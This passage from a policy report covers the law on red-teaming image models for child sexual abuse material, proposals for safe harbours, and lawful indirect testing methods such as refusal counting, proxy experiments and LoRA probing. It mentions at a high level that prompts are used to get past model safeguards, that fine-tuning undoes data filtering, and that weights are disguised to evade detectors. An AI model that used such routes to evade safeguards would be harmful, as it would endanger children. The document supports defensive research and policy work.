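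Many judges faulted the warrant because a magistrate in Virginia had authorised searches of computers far outside her district. Appeal courts mostly allowed the evidence anyway because they found that the agents had acted in good faith. In *United States v. Anzalone* (2019), a federal appeal court also rejected the argument that the FBI's conduct in running the site was so outrageous that the prosecution should fail. Entrapment was a weak argument for these defendants because they had found Playpen without encouragement from the FBI.

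Police in Queensland, Australia, ran a similar site, Childs Play, for much longer. They took it over in October 2016, after its Canadian administrator was arrested in the United States, and closed it 11 months later. The administrator had posted a monthly message containing an abuse image, partly to show he was still in control, and the officers who impersonated him did the same. Police credited the operation with identifying offenders and rescuing children in several countries, but press accounts of the results are much less precise than the FBI's figures for Playpen.

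The objection to both operations is that children were harmed again. Users kept exchanging photographs of real abuse while the police controlled the servers, and nobody could retrieve the copies they downloaded. The Norwegian newspaper VG, which exposed the Childs Play operation in October 2017, interviewed a mother who objected to the police using images of her daughter as bait. The Justice Department defended the Playpen operation by saying that FBI agents had posted no abuse images themselves and that closing the site at once would have let its users escape.

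The rescues make that answer hard to dismiss for a short operation, but it is weaker for one that lasted 11 months and in which officers posted an image. Red-teaming with synthetic images need not circulate pictures of real victims, so it should do much less harm than a police operation like this. Its benefit is less certain, though, because fixing a model may prevent future images but does not help the police find a child who is being abused now.

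### Whether red-teamers should have similar authority

The police schemes suggest what an authorisation for red-teaming might need to contain. The last column of this table is a proposal, not current law.

| Condition | FBI guidelines | UK, section 29B | Australian controlled operations | German synthetic images | Possible rule for red-teaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity | Needed for evidence, cover or preventing serious injury | Necessary and proportionate; lawful options considered | Suspected serious offence; unlawful conduct kept to what is needed | Other means hopeless or much harder | Lawful test material could not answer the question |
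| Named person | Supervisor briefs each undercover employee | Authorisation identifies the source | Authority identifies the participants | Court told how officers were prepared | List of everyone who may prompt, view or delete |
| Prior approval | Yes, within the FBI or Justice Department; emergency exceptions | Yes, by an official in the public body | Yes, by an officer in the agency | Yes, by a court; emergency exception | Yes, by someone outside the company |
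| Time limit | Six months, renewable | Normally 12 months for adults | Three months before outside extension | Set by the court | Length of one planned test |
| Record | File of applications and decisions | Written notice of grounds and conduct | General register | Written consent | Log of prompts, results and deletions |
| Review | Annual committee report | Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Ombudsman's inspections | Court decides on extensions | Outside inspection and a public summary |

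The case for giving red-teamers similar authority is partly that governments already let officers commit crimes when the expected benefit is large enough. In Playpen, that included leaving real abuse images online. Unlike a sting, red-teaming deceives no human suspect and puts nobody's liberty at risk. The developer is also the only party that can test a model before release, when fixing it can still prevent the first illegal image, whereas police usually get involved after someone has misused it.

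The main reply is that police powers depend on public accountability, which companies lack. Officers answer to courts, ministers and independent inspectors, and defence lawyers can question their methods at trial. A company that authorised its own tests would decide that the crime was necessary, see the result and choose whether to tell anyone. It would also have a commercial interest in a reassuring result.

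Public accountability is weaker than this reply assumes. British officials notify a judge only after granting an authorisation, and a newspaper rather than a regulator told the public about Childs Play. Former FBI agent Mike German complained to The Washington Times (2022) that the bureau does not tell Americans how it interprets its own rules. These weaknesses are a reason to supervise testers more closely than the police are supervised, not a reason to let companies supervise themselves.

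The accountability objection therefore rules out letting testers authorise themselves, but not a scheme in which a public body chooses the testers and checks their work. The UK's planned technology testing defence could become such a scheme if ministers attach strict enough conditions. Germany's court approval is a better model than the FBI's internal committee because a judge has no stake in the operation.

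Necessity is harder for red-teamers to prove than for police. An undercover officer who must upload an image to enter a forum has few alternatives, but a developer can learn a lot about its filters by testing them with lawful material. Permission to generate CSAM should cover only what can't be learned that way, such as whether a modified model from an offenders' forum does what its seller promises. It would also need to cap the number of images, because testing software can send thousands of prompts overnight, whereas a police authorisation typically describes particular acts by particular people.

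Red-teamers have much less need for secrecy than the police, who must protect officers' identities and continuing investigations. A public register could name each authorised organisation and list how many tests it ran, how many illegal outputs they produced and whether the developer fixed the faults. This information would not show offenders how to repeat the attacks.

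## Safe harbours: protection from prosecutors and from AI companies

The United States has no official scheme for licensing testers like the one the UK is planning. American researchers have instead asked for a safe harbour, meaning a promise in law, policy or contract that nobody will punish conduct that meets stated conditions. Prosecutors can charge testers over what a model produces, and the company that runs the model can close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms. A promise that protects testers from either prosecutors or the company usually doesn't protect them from the other, as the table shows for a tester who generates CSAM.

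| Source of the promise | Federal charges | State charges | Lawsuit by the company | Account ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act of Congress | Protected | Only if the Act overrides state law | Only if the Act says so | Only if the Act says so |
| Justice Department policy | Protected until withdrawn | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| State law | No protection | Protected in that state | Only if the law says so | Only if the law says so |
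| Company's promise not to sue | No protection | No protection | Protected from that company | No protection |
| Company's promise not to ban | No protection | No protection | No protection | Protected |

### A federal law for testers

During the Grok scandal, Pfefferkorn (2026) argued for a new law in *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*, published in The New York Times. She urged Congress to hold immediate hearings and create a safe harbour for companies that responsibly test their models for CSAM, according to Newser's *Child Pornography Laws Have a Major Flaw* (2026). She noted that the Justice Department protected computer security researchers only in 2022, after major hacks by Russian adversaries, and argued that AI testing could not wait years for the same protection.

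Pfefferkorn wants a short, narrow statute. The example she gave Mithani was the REPORT Act of May 2024, which made companies keep the material they report to NCMEC for a year because police had been running out of time to investigate. It passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote. A safe harbour for testers would be harder to pass because members of Congress would be voting to let someone create illegal images, whereas the REPORT Act increased companies' duties to report and preserve evidence.

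A safe harbour law would have to cover production, receipt and distribution as well as possession, under both the child pornography offences in section 2252A and the obscenity offence in section 1466A. If it protected only possession, it would repeat the weakness of the existing federal defences. Congress would also have to override state law, or a tester with federal protection could still face charges in the state where they work.

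Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), of Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, reached a similar conclusion from the technical side. *Position* sets out who in the United States may do what with CSAM. Hotlines such as NCMEC may hold it and train detection software on it, but may not test whether a model can generate it. According to the paper, only law enforcement may run such tests, and police forces may lack the money or the expertise.

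They ask policymakers to create a way for "vetted institutions" to carry out secure tests of limited scope. Pfefferkorn's proposal would mainly protect developers, but a statute could cover both groups. A developer can test a model repeatedly during training and fix it before release. An outside institution can't do that as easily, but it could compare several companies' models and would have less reason to hope for a reassuring result.

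### What prosecutors could promise without Congress

The Justice Department could act sooner by announcing that it will not charge testers. Pfefferkorn calls such an announcement a comfort letter. The precedent is the department's May 2022 policy on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That law makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, so researchers who broke into a device to find a weakness risked prosecution even if they reported it to the manufacturer.

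Under the 2022 policy, federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The Department of Justice announcement defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harming anyone and use the findings primarily to make that type of device or service, or its users, safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owners does not qualify, even if they call it research.

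The policy also requires prosecutors to consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any charge under the Act. If the section advises against the charge, prosecutors must inform the Deputy Attorney General and in some cases get approval. A policy on CSAM testing could give the same role to the department's Child Exploitation and Obscenity Section, so that specialists would see every proposed case against a tester.

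The existing policy covers only the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so a tester who generates CSAM could meet every condition in it and still face charges over the image. Even for hacking, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra, researchers cannot treat the policy as a concrete assurance against liability, because it has no effect on civil claims under the same Act. It also does not bind state prosecutors.

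A policy for CSAM tests would need stricter conditions than the department's 2022 wording. A security researcher can usually avoid harm by leaving other people's data alone, but a CSAM tester may produce a recognisable picture of a real child without meaning to.

The president could give similar instructions by executive order. A later administration can cancel instructions issued either way. Mithani points out that President Trump revoked President Biden's executive orders on AI within days of taking office. One of those orders had led to a government report that called for more research into red-teaming for CSAM and noted the legal barriers to it.

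Cancellation would be especially dangerous for CSAM testers because federal law sets no time limit on prosecuting felonies under section 2252A. An image generated under one administration's promise could lead to charges under another, many years later. American courts sometimes bar the prosecution of a person who reasonably relied on an official's assurance that an act was legal. A tester might struggle to use that defence, because under a non-prosecution policy the act is still illegal and prosecutors promise only not to charge anyone for it.

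A company could also negotiate a private agreement with the department. Pfefferkorn objects that this does not scale, since each company would need its own agreement. It would also favour companies that can afford Washington lawyers, and a university research group would have little to bargain with.

England has had a limited safe harbour since 2004, when the Crown Prosecution Service and police chiefs signed a memorandum to reassure people who run computer networks and may have to copy an illegal image to report it. It lists what prosecutors should consider, such as how the person found the image and how quickly they reported it. The signatories intended it for people who come across abuse material at work, so it offers little protection to someone who deliberately generates it.

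### New York's bill

The New York bill that OpenAI supports would do much less for testers than its name suggests. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced matching versions of the "child sexual abuse material prevention act" in January 2025, as A3997 and S3174. In its *Memorandum of Support*, OpenAI welcomes "clear statutory protections" for reporting such material and for work to detect, classify, monitor and mitigate it.

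The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S3174* (2025) would amend only section 245.15 of the state's Penal Law, which prohibits spreading intimate images of a person without consent. That section already exempts the reporting of unlawful conduct. The bill would extend the exemption to investigations and preventive work, when done in collaboration with law enforcement or NCMEC.

The bill does not change article 263 of the Penal Law, which contains New York's offences of possessing and promoting sexual images of children. Section 245.15 requires an intention to harm the person shown, so a genuine tester would rarely commit that offence. The bill might reassure a company that passes intimate images to the police, but it would not permit anyone to generate CSAM.

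The Assembly version was still in committee in November 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A3997* (2025), and the Senate version was still before the Codes Committee in April 2026. Both will lapse at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes them.

### Bills in Congress

Three recent bills in Congress deal with neighbouring problems, but none of them would protect a tester who generates CSAM.

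The closest proposal is the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced in July 2025. The bill would encourage developers to screen training data for CSAM and give legal protection to companies that follow its guidelines in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*. This would help a developer that finds abuse images in a dataset, but the bill does not address prompting the finished model to generate new ones.

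The Safe Cloud Storage Act is a better guide to how Congress might protect testers. It would shield cloud companies from criminal charges and civil claims when they store CSAM for law enforcement. BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) explains that a company qualifies only if it meets security requirements and has a contract with a police or prosecuting agency. Congress Docket's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) records that the Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026 and that it reached the House the next day. Senators were therefore willing to let private companies handle illegal images under strict conditions. A testing law could use the same structure, although storing evidence for the police is easier to defend than creating new images.

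Another bill would make an exemption for testers more important by increasing the penalties they risk. In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ENFORCE Act, which would give people who create or distribute CSAM with generative AI the same penalties as other child pornography offenders (Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Blumenthal, Lee, Kennedy Bill to Prosecute AI-Generated CSAM Passes Senate Unanimously* (2025)). Any of these bills that has not become law lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

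### Who should qualify

Some people reasonably fear that offenders would pose as safety workers to exploit a safe harbour. For example, a software engineer caught with hundreds of images on a home computer could claim to have been studying the model, and prosecutors would have to show otherwise.

Pfefferkorn told Mithani that Congress could limit immunity to people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. This would make false claims easy to expose, because it is simple to check whether a contract was signed before the test. But it would leave out academics, charities and journalists who test without an invitation, and it would let each company choose who may examine its product.

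A contract requirement also works badly for models that anyone can download. Kale and colleagues report that open-source models currently produce most AI-generated abuse material and are the basis for most models optimised to produce it. If an anonymous hobbyist modifies such a model and uploads it to a public site, there may be no developer to hire a tester. The site could hire one, but only if the statute covered platforms that host models as well as the companies that build them. Vetted institutions could test these models, since they would need approval from an official but no invitation from a company.

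Another objection, which Pfefferkorn has heard in Congress, is that a safe harbour would be "just helping Big Tech, and Big Tech ought to be punished, not helped". She replies that tens of millions of people use these models every day and the public benefits if they are safer. Pixel Envy agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI, which markets Grok as unfiltered, has much interest in making it safer in ways unrelated to CSAM.

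A safe harbour can't make an unwilling company test, but it would remove a respectable excuse for not testing. It need not shield companies from liability for their products. Michigan Public (2026) reports a class action against SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, and Stability AI, which alleges that people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of children. An immunity limited to authorised tests would give neither company a defence to that lawsuit. Congress could also make the immunity less of a favour to companies by requiring them to report their results to a public body in return, so that a company could not find a serious flaw and release the model without disclosing it.

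### Protection from the company being tested

Most red-teaming produces nothing criminal, so the people who do it face a more immediate threat from AI companies than from prosecutors. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibit research into most sensitive flaws. It also found that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. One artist repeatedly lost access to the image generator Midjourney after showing that it reproduced copyrighted pictures. The evidence comes largely from the 23 authors' experience and conversations with colleagues, so it shows that suspensions happen but not how often.

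Researchers have proposed that AI companies make two voluntary promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue a researcher who acts in good faith and follows the company's rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and waive any conflicting terms of service. In return, the researcher would report flaws promptly, protect users' privacy and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

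The technical safe harbour is a company's promise not to suspend the researcher's account or otherwise block the work. Researchers need this too because a ban can end a project without a lawsuit, and may cut off access they need for other research. Companies find this promise harder to give, since a red-teamer's prompts can look exactly like an abuser's. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits vouch for accounts, or at least offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

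Longpre and colleagues argue that the company should not be the sole judge of good faith, since it has an interest in silencing critics. In a blog post published with the paper, they noted that Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge good faith in their existing protections for security researchers.

After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere, a Canadian developer, already allowed stress testing of its service but made no explicit legal promise. A later policy brief from Stanford HAI assessed seven leading developers and found that none comprehensively protected outside research.

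In 2025 many of the same researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper on how outsiders report flaws. They proposed a standard report form and rules of engagement for researchers, and asked companies to run disclosure programmes that cover all kinds of flaws and include legal safe harbours. They also wanted a shared system, which AI still lacks, for passing reports to every company affected.

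Since then, companies have mainly responded by inviting particular kinds of test. In August 2024, for example, Anthropic offered selected researchers up to $15,000 for finding general methods of defeating its safeguards. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to sue over it, and to relax conflicting terms of service. Adoption is voluntary, so a tester has to check the current policy for each product.

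### The EU code of practice

Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have made a more uniform promise. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, commits companies to give independent evaluators free access to those models after release. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing their findings.

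The promise applies only if evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

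This resembles what Longpre and colleagues asked for, and covers account bans as well as lawsuits. But the company selects the evaluators using criteria it publishes, so a researcher who just opens an account and starts testing cannot rely on it. The code is also mainly about catastrophic risks. The four risks that every signatory must assess include cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, but not CSAM.

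### The Copyright Office's decision

American researchers also feared Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A company could have argued that a prompt written to defeat a chatbot's safeguards bypassed such a measure.

Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption, with support from the Justice Department and members of Congress. In October 2024 the office recommended against it, largely because it thought researchers did not need one. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the office concluded that several common techniques do not violate section 1201 on their own:

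- using prompts to get past a model's safeguards
- opening a new account after a ban
- getting round limits on how many requests a user can send

The ruling gives a researcher a good answer to a threat of legal action under section 1201, but these techniques still carry other legal risks. Opening a new account after a ban can breach the company's terms, and a company could try a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A researcher who breaks encryption to study something other than security may still violate section 1201 itself. The office considers new exemptions every three years, so researchers can request one again in 2027.

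### xAI's lawsuit against a user

On 14 July 2026, xAI sued Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old man from South Carolina, for allegedly using Grok to make CSAM. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* describes it as apparently the first case an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. Police had arrested Harwood in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors, according to Aaj TV's *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualised 'deepfakes'* (2026).

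The company filed the claim in a federal court in Texas. It alleges that Harwood broke its terms of service by turning non-sexual photographs into sexually explicit images, Maruf reported for CNN in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*. According to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*, xAI also accuses him of writing "misleading prompts" to get past Grok's safeguards and calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control". The company wants damages and a permanent ban on his use of Grok (Quartz, 2026).

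Nothing in the reported allegations suggests that Harwood was testing Grok or claimed to be. The case therefore does not show that xAI would sue a researcher, and no court has accepted xAI's arguments. xAI also has reason to blame users for misuse, since it is defending lawsuits that blame Grok.

The way xAI built its case still matters to testers, because red-teamers write misleading prompts to get past safeguards and usually break the terms of service when they do. PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the company also complains of "significant legal risk and reputational damage". A researcher who publishes an embarrassing flaw may damage a company's reputation far more than a private user does. A written promise not to sue would protect researchers from this kind of claim, but good intentions alone might not, because a person can breach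 a contract without meaning any harm.

### Why a company cannot waive criminal law

Company safe harbours come from computer security, where the owner's permission often determines whether accessing a system is a crime. If a bank hires someone to break into its network, that person is authorised, so they do not commit the offence of unauthorised access.

CSAM law works differently because the offence does not depend on whether the model's owner gave permission. Congress and Parliament prohibited the images to protect children, and a company can't give up that protection on children's behalf. The state decides whether to prosecute, and it is not bound by a contract between the developer and the tester. A signed letter from the developer would not make the image legal, but the tester could use it as evidence of an honest purpose, which might persuade a prosecutor not to bring charges or a judge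 to pass a lighter sentence.

A company may also be legally unable to keep a test confidential. Kale and colleagues note that American AI providers must report apparent CSAM on their services to NCMEC. xAI says it made 73,604 such reports in 2026 and suspended 52,222 accounts. A promise not to sue or ban a researcher does not cancel the duty to report. If an outside tester's prompt produces an illegal image on the company's server, the company may have to report the tester, and the REPORT Act then requires it to preserve the evidence for a year.

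## Designing a test that produces nothing illegal

A tester without official authority or a safe harbour can learn a lot about a model from tests that are unlikely to produce anything illegal. Such tests are seldom needed for terrorist propaganda or encouragement to self-harm, because a tester can usually ask the model for these in private and read the real answer. Testing for CSAM, or for attack instructions in the UK, requires more indirect methods.

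From least to most risky, a tester can review the training data and filters, count refusals in text, test lawful parts of the forbidden content, read the model's internal activity, ask an authorised partner to run the test, or try to elicit the content directly.

### Why standard safety methods do not fit

Kale and colleagues argue that AI safety research assumes a kind of access that testers cannot have when the content is CSAM. A team that wants to stop a model from writing malware can collect examples, train a filter on them, prompt the model until it fails and publish a benchmark. With CSAM, most developers cannot hold the examples, nobody can publish the benchmark, and prompting the model this way may be a crime. Even methods for making a model resist harmful retraining often involve training it on the harmful task first.

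Some of the difficulties they describe are practical rather than legal. Offenders work together to get round safeguards, so the prompts testers invent may look nothing like the ones offenders use. Developers usually describe their safeguards only in general terms, which makes it hard for outsiders to know what to test.

Kale and colleagues argue that child safety needs more than consistent use of existing methods, even if disinformation and extremist content raise similar technical problems, because the law rules some of those methods out entirely. This is convincing for prompting and benchmarks, but less so for cleaning training data, where developers already have tools that work without showing anyone the images. New methods would still be useful under better laws, because even a tester with full legal authority would have good reason to prefer a test that creates fewer abuse images.

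### Reviewing training data and filters

The least risky approach is to examine the model's training data. Organisations such as NCMEC supply hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and developers can check each picture in a dataset against them without anyone opening it. The check is worth making because investigators have found CSAM in datasets used to train popular models, but a developer needs a reporting procedure ready before starting.

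Hash matching finds only images that somebody has already catalogued. To find new ones, developers use classifiers, which estimate what an image shows. Thorn's *Safety by Design One Year of Progress* warns that general adult-content filters may miss signals specific to CSAM and recommends specialised tools and expert review.

A model trained on no illegal images can still learn to produce them, because it may combine what it learns from innocent pictures of children with what it learns from adult pornography. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), guidance written with the nonprofit All Tech Is Human, therefore recommends that developers of open-source models try to keep pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content.

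A developer can also test each filter separately on lawful material, for example by checking whether an age estimator recognises children in ordinary photographs. Outsiders can rarely run such tests. The tests can reveal a broken filter, but they can't show whether the filters work together or what the model will do when the filters fail.

### Measuring refusals in text

A developer can disconnect the image generator and send requests only to the chatbot or filter that decides whether to pass them on. The test records whether the system refused, and no image can result. An outsider usually cannot do this with a commercial product, and sending the same request to a live image generator is direct elicitation, even if the outsider is confident that it will refuse.

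When testing whether a model will give attack instructions, a tester can limit the reply to its first few words. These usually show whether the model is refusing, and they are too short to help a terrorist. But they can mislead, because a model may begin with a warning and then comply, or agree and then write nonsense.

The test should include harmless prompts too, such as a request for a picture of a birthday party or a question from a parent worried about grooming. Otherwise a filter that blocks every mention of children would get a perfect score. The Tech Coalition also recommends testing in several languages and over several turns of a conversation, since a fixed list of single prompts may miss new threats.

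Refusal tests are easy to run and repeat, but they do not measure what the image generator would produce if a request got through. They are least useful for open models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its filters.

### Testing lawful components

Thorn's 2024 guidance suggests a way to estimate whether a model could produce CSAM without asking for any. The tester checks separately whether the model can produce adult sexual content, including of a specific person, and whether it can depict children. If it does both readily, and is good at combining things it learned separately (compositional generalisation), it may also be able to produce CSAM. Thorn's *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, an earlier submission to the US standards agency NIST, calls this approach "propensity testing".

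Kale and colleagues tested the underlying idea with harmless pictures of faces. They trained image models on people with blonde hair and on people wearing glasses, but never on anyone with both. Given enough training pictures, the models could produce blonde people wearing glasses.

The component test measures what a model could do, not whether its safeguards work. Almost every general image model can depict children, so in practice the result depends on whether the model can produce adult nudity. A model with excellent safeguards against sexual images of children would get the same result as one with none. A tester also cannot multiply the two success rates to estimate how often a model would produce CSAM. If a model produces nudity in half of attempts and a child in nine out of ten, it would not necessarily produce CSAM in 45% of attempts, because the developer may have trained it to refuse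 that combination.

A model that fails to produce nudity may still be unsafe. Mai and colleagues cite research in which image-editing functions brought back nudity that developers thought they had removed. A tester should therefore check every function the product offers, including editing.

This approach carries more legal risk than counting refusals because it generates sexual images, and a request for adult nudity could return a person who looks 16. Thorn's submission to NIST has a separate category for models that produce CSAM without being explicitly asked. Testers can reduce this risk by asking for people who are clearly middle-aged and by never mentioning youth and nudity in the same session.

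### The "child wearing glasses" experiments

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, studied whether removing pictures of children from training data would stop a model from producing CSAM. They could not lawfully generate CSAM, so they tried to generate images of a child wearing glasses instead. They chose glasses because, like nudity, glasses can affect how recognisable a person is and whether that person looks like a child.

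The researchers first compared more than 20 automatic methods for finding children in captioned pictures. The best found 93.9% of the pictures of children in one test set but wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. They used it to remove pictures of children from two public datasets, one with 2.3 million varied pictures and one with 34.3 million pictures of people's faces. They estimated that about 9,800 pictures of children remained in the smaller dataset and about 519,000 in the larger one, where the filter found only 87.3% of such pictures.

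They then trained image models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of each dataset, keeping the other settings the same. Paid raters judged whether the resulting images showed a child wearing glasses.

The researchers measured difficulty as the smallest number of attempts that would give a user at least a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. With ordinary prompts, a user needed 12 attempts on the filtered model trained on the smaller dataset and nine on the one trained on the larger dataset. These figures imply success rates of about 23% and 30% per attempt.

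Filtering did have some effect. Raters were much less confident that images from the filtered models showed a child wearing glasses, and the average apparent age of the children they did see rose from between seven and eight to about 15, which is still well under 18.

Most of the protection disappeared when the researchers trained the filtered models further on pictures of children. For the smaller dataset, a user then needed only one more attempt than with the unfiltered model, and for the larger one, no extra attempts. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. The researchers concluded that filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones.

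A perfect filter would not have solved this problem. The researchers simulated one by testing an existing model on a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. Prompts alone never produced the character. After further training on pictures of the character, the model showed it wearing glasses in 87 out of 100 images.

The experiments have two important limits. The models learned from far fewer pictures than commercial ones do, although the researchers expect filtering to be less effective on larger datasets because it would miss more pictures of children. Also, some of the children left in the data were presumably wearing glasses, so the main experiment does not prove that a model can combine two things it has never seen together, though the Kale experiment with blonde hair does.

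### Whether results from a stand-in carry over

A proxy test uses lawful material to stand in for material that a tester cannot lawfully make or hold. Creţu and colleagues, for example, use images of a child wearing glasses as a stand-in for CSAM. They acknowledge that CSAM is more complex. Their images show faces and clothed bodies, whereas abuse images may involve particular poses or hide the face. They cannot check how much these differences matter, because that would mean generating CSAM.

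A team may build a detector that works very well on stand-ins and still not know whether it will recognise actual illegal content. Mai and colleagues list this problem among the field's open questions.

Whether a stand-in is good enough depends on what the tester wants to know. Glasses are a reasonable choice for testing whether a model can combine two familiar ideas, but they can't test a product's safeguards, because no company tries to stop its model from drawing children in glasses. Testing safeguards requires a stand-in that the product also blocks, such as adult nudity on a service that prohibits it.

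Bad results from a stand-in are more informative than good ones. If a filter can't stop a model from drawing a child in glasses, there is little reason to trust it against determined offenders. But even a filter that passes this test may fail against offenders who use other methods or more computing power. Creţu and colleagues similarly argue that counting attempts can show that a defence is too weak but may not show that it is strong enough.

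The best check is to compare the stand-in with the real material in a small number of cases. An authorised organisation could run both tests on several models and see whether the same models do worst on both. If so, other testers could use the stand-in with more confidence.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Offenders often adapt open image models with small add-on files called LoRAs (short for low-rank adaptations), which adjust a model's weights so that it specialises in a particular subject or style. Websites that host these files need to know which ones produce CSAM, but cannot lawfully try them out. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, developed a method called Gaussian probing that classifies add-ons without generating an image. It works as follows:

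1. Load the add-on into the image model that it modifies.
2. Feed in random noise, which is what an image model normally starts from, without a prompt.
3. Let the model begin turning the noise into a picture, and record the activity in selected internal layers at each step.
4. Average these records over the steps, then over many samples of noise. The result is one list of numbers that describes how the model behaves with the add-on.
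5. Train a simple classifier on lists from add-ons whose purpose the researchers already know, then use it to classify new add-ons.

The researchers never convert the model's internal state into a picture. A team that copies the method should keep only the averages, in case the full records count as data that someone could convert into an image. The researchers also chose not to search for inputs that would improve the classifier. Such a search might have led the model towards generating CSAM, and a court might have treated the search as an attempt to generate it.

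They tested the method on about 1,000 ordinary and adult add-ons from a public website, and on CSAM add-ons that authorised organisations held. The researchers, who work at MIT, Boston University and Thorn, never possessed the CSAM add-ons themselves. The method caught all of them, for three different image models:

| Image model | CSAM add-ons tested | CSAM add-ons caught | Ordinary add-ons wrongly flagged as CSAM | Miss rate that the sample cannot rule out |
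| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest | 18 | 18 | Under 1% | About 15% |
| Medium | 34 | 34 | Under 1% | About 8% |
| Largest | 74 | 74 | 4.21% | About 4% |

The last column comes from the same formula as the number of attempts in the glasses experiments. If the method missed 15% of CSAM add-ons, it would still catch 18 out of 18 about 5% of the time. The WebWire press release *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* calls the method "100 percent accurate" at identifying CSAM models. This is true of the add-ons in the study, but the samples were small and the figure leaves out false alarms.

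False alarms would matter a lot on a large website. Suppose users upload 100,000 add-ons for the largest model, and 100 of them produce CSAM. At the error rate in the study, the method would flag all 100 along with about 4,200 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 43 would be correct. The method could still save a lot of work by clearing the other 95,700 files, but a website should not report someone to the police based on a flag alone.

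About 2% to 4% of adult add-ons were also flagged as CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that some of these may be CSAM add-ons that nobody had noticed, so the true error rate could be lower.

The paper also tests only whether someone trained an add-on directly on CSAM. This is narrower than Suriyakumar's claim in the press release that the method lets websites and police "actually test whether a model is capable of generating CSAM". The paper does not assess ordinary models, which may be able to produce CSAM without an add-on, or combinations of add-ons that are harmless separately.

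Offenders will try to disguise their files, so in a separate test with adult content, the researchers altered the add-ons' weights without changing what the add-ons produced. They then measured how often each classifier ranked a random adult add-on above a random ordinary one. This rate fell from 92% to 83% for a classifier that read the weights directly, but rose slightly for probing, from 92% to 94%. The researchers tried only one kind of disguise, and they ask other researchers to report weaknesses to them privately.

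In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid running the model by examining how an add-on changes its weights. In the simplest case, the change to a layer is Δ*W* = γ*wa*ᵀ, where *a* is the cue that triggers the add-on, *w* is what it adds to the picture and γ is its strength. The researchers used a standard mathematical technique to extract *w*, the strongest direction of change, from each layer. Changing the trigger word or the strength should leave *w* much the same.

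Researchers trained 300 add-ons on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults. Given two add-ons from different age groups, a classifier ranked them correctly about 99% of the time. When the researchers hid an add-on's subject behind a secret trigger, they could still partly recover the subject, which ordinary prompting might not have done.

However, Africa and colleagues did not test any CSAM add-ons. A detector that recognises only childhood would also flag an add-on for illustrating picture books. It would need to recognise sexual content as well, and nobody yet knows how well it would detect the two together. The probing study provides stronger evidence because it used real examples.

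Both methods require someone to hold a copy of the suspect add-on. A hosting website may already have the file on its servers, but an independent researcher would have to download it and take on legal risk under laws against image-generators.

### Asking an authorised partner

A tester can design the experiment and let an organisation with legal authority carry it out. The tester sends instructions, and the organisation keeps any illegal material and returns only numbers. The probing researchers worked this way.

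Working through partners is the only indirect method that can show how a model behaves with real CSAM, but it is slow. David Rust-Smith, the Thorn engineer, told Mithani that it "limits the velocity" of the work. Partners' constraints can also reduce the size of an experiment. Suriyakumar and colleagues used only four noise samples per add-on for the largest image model, compared with 512 for the others, because of security requirements and limited computing power.

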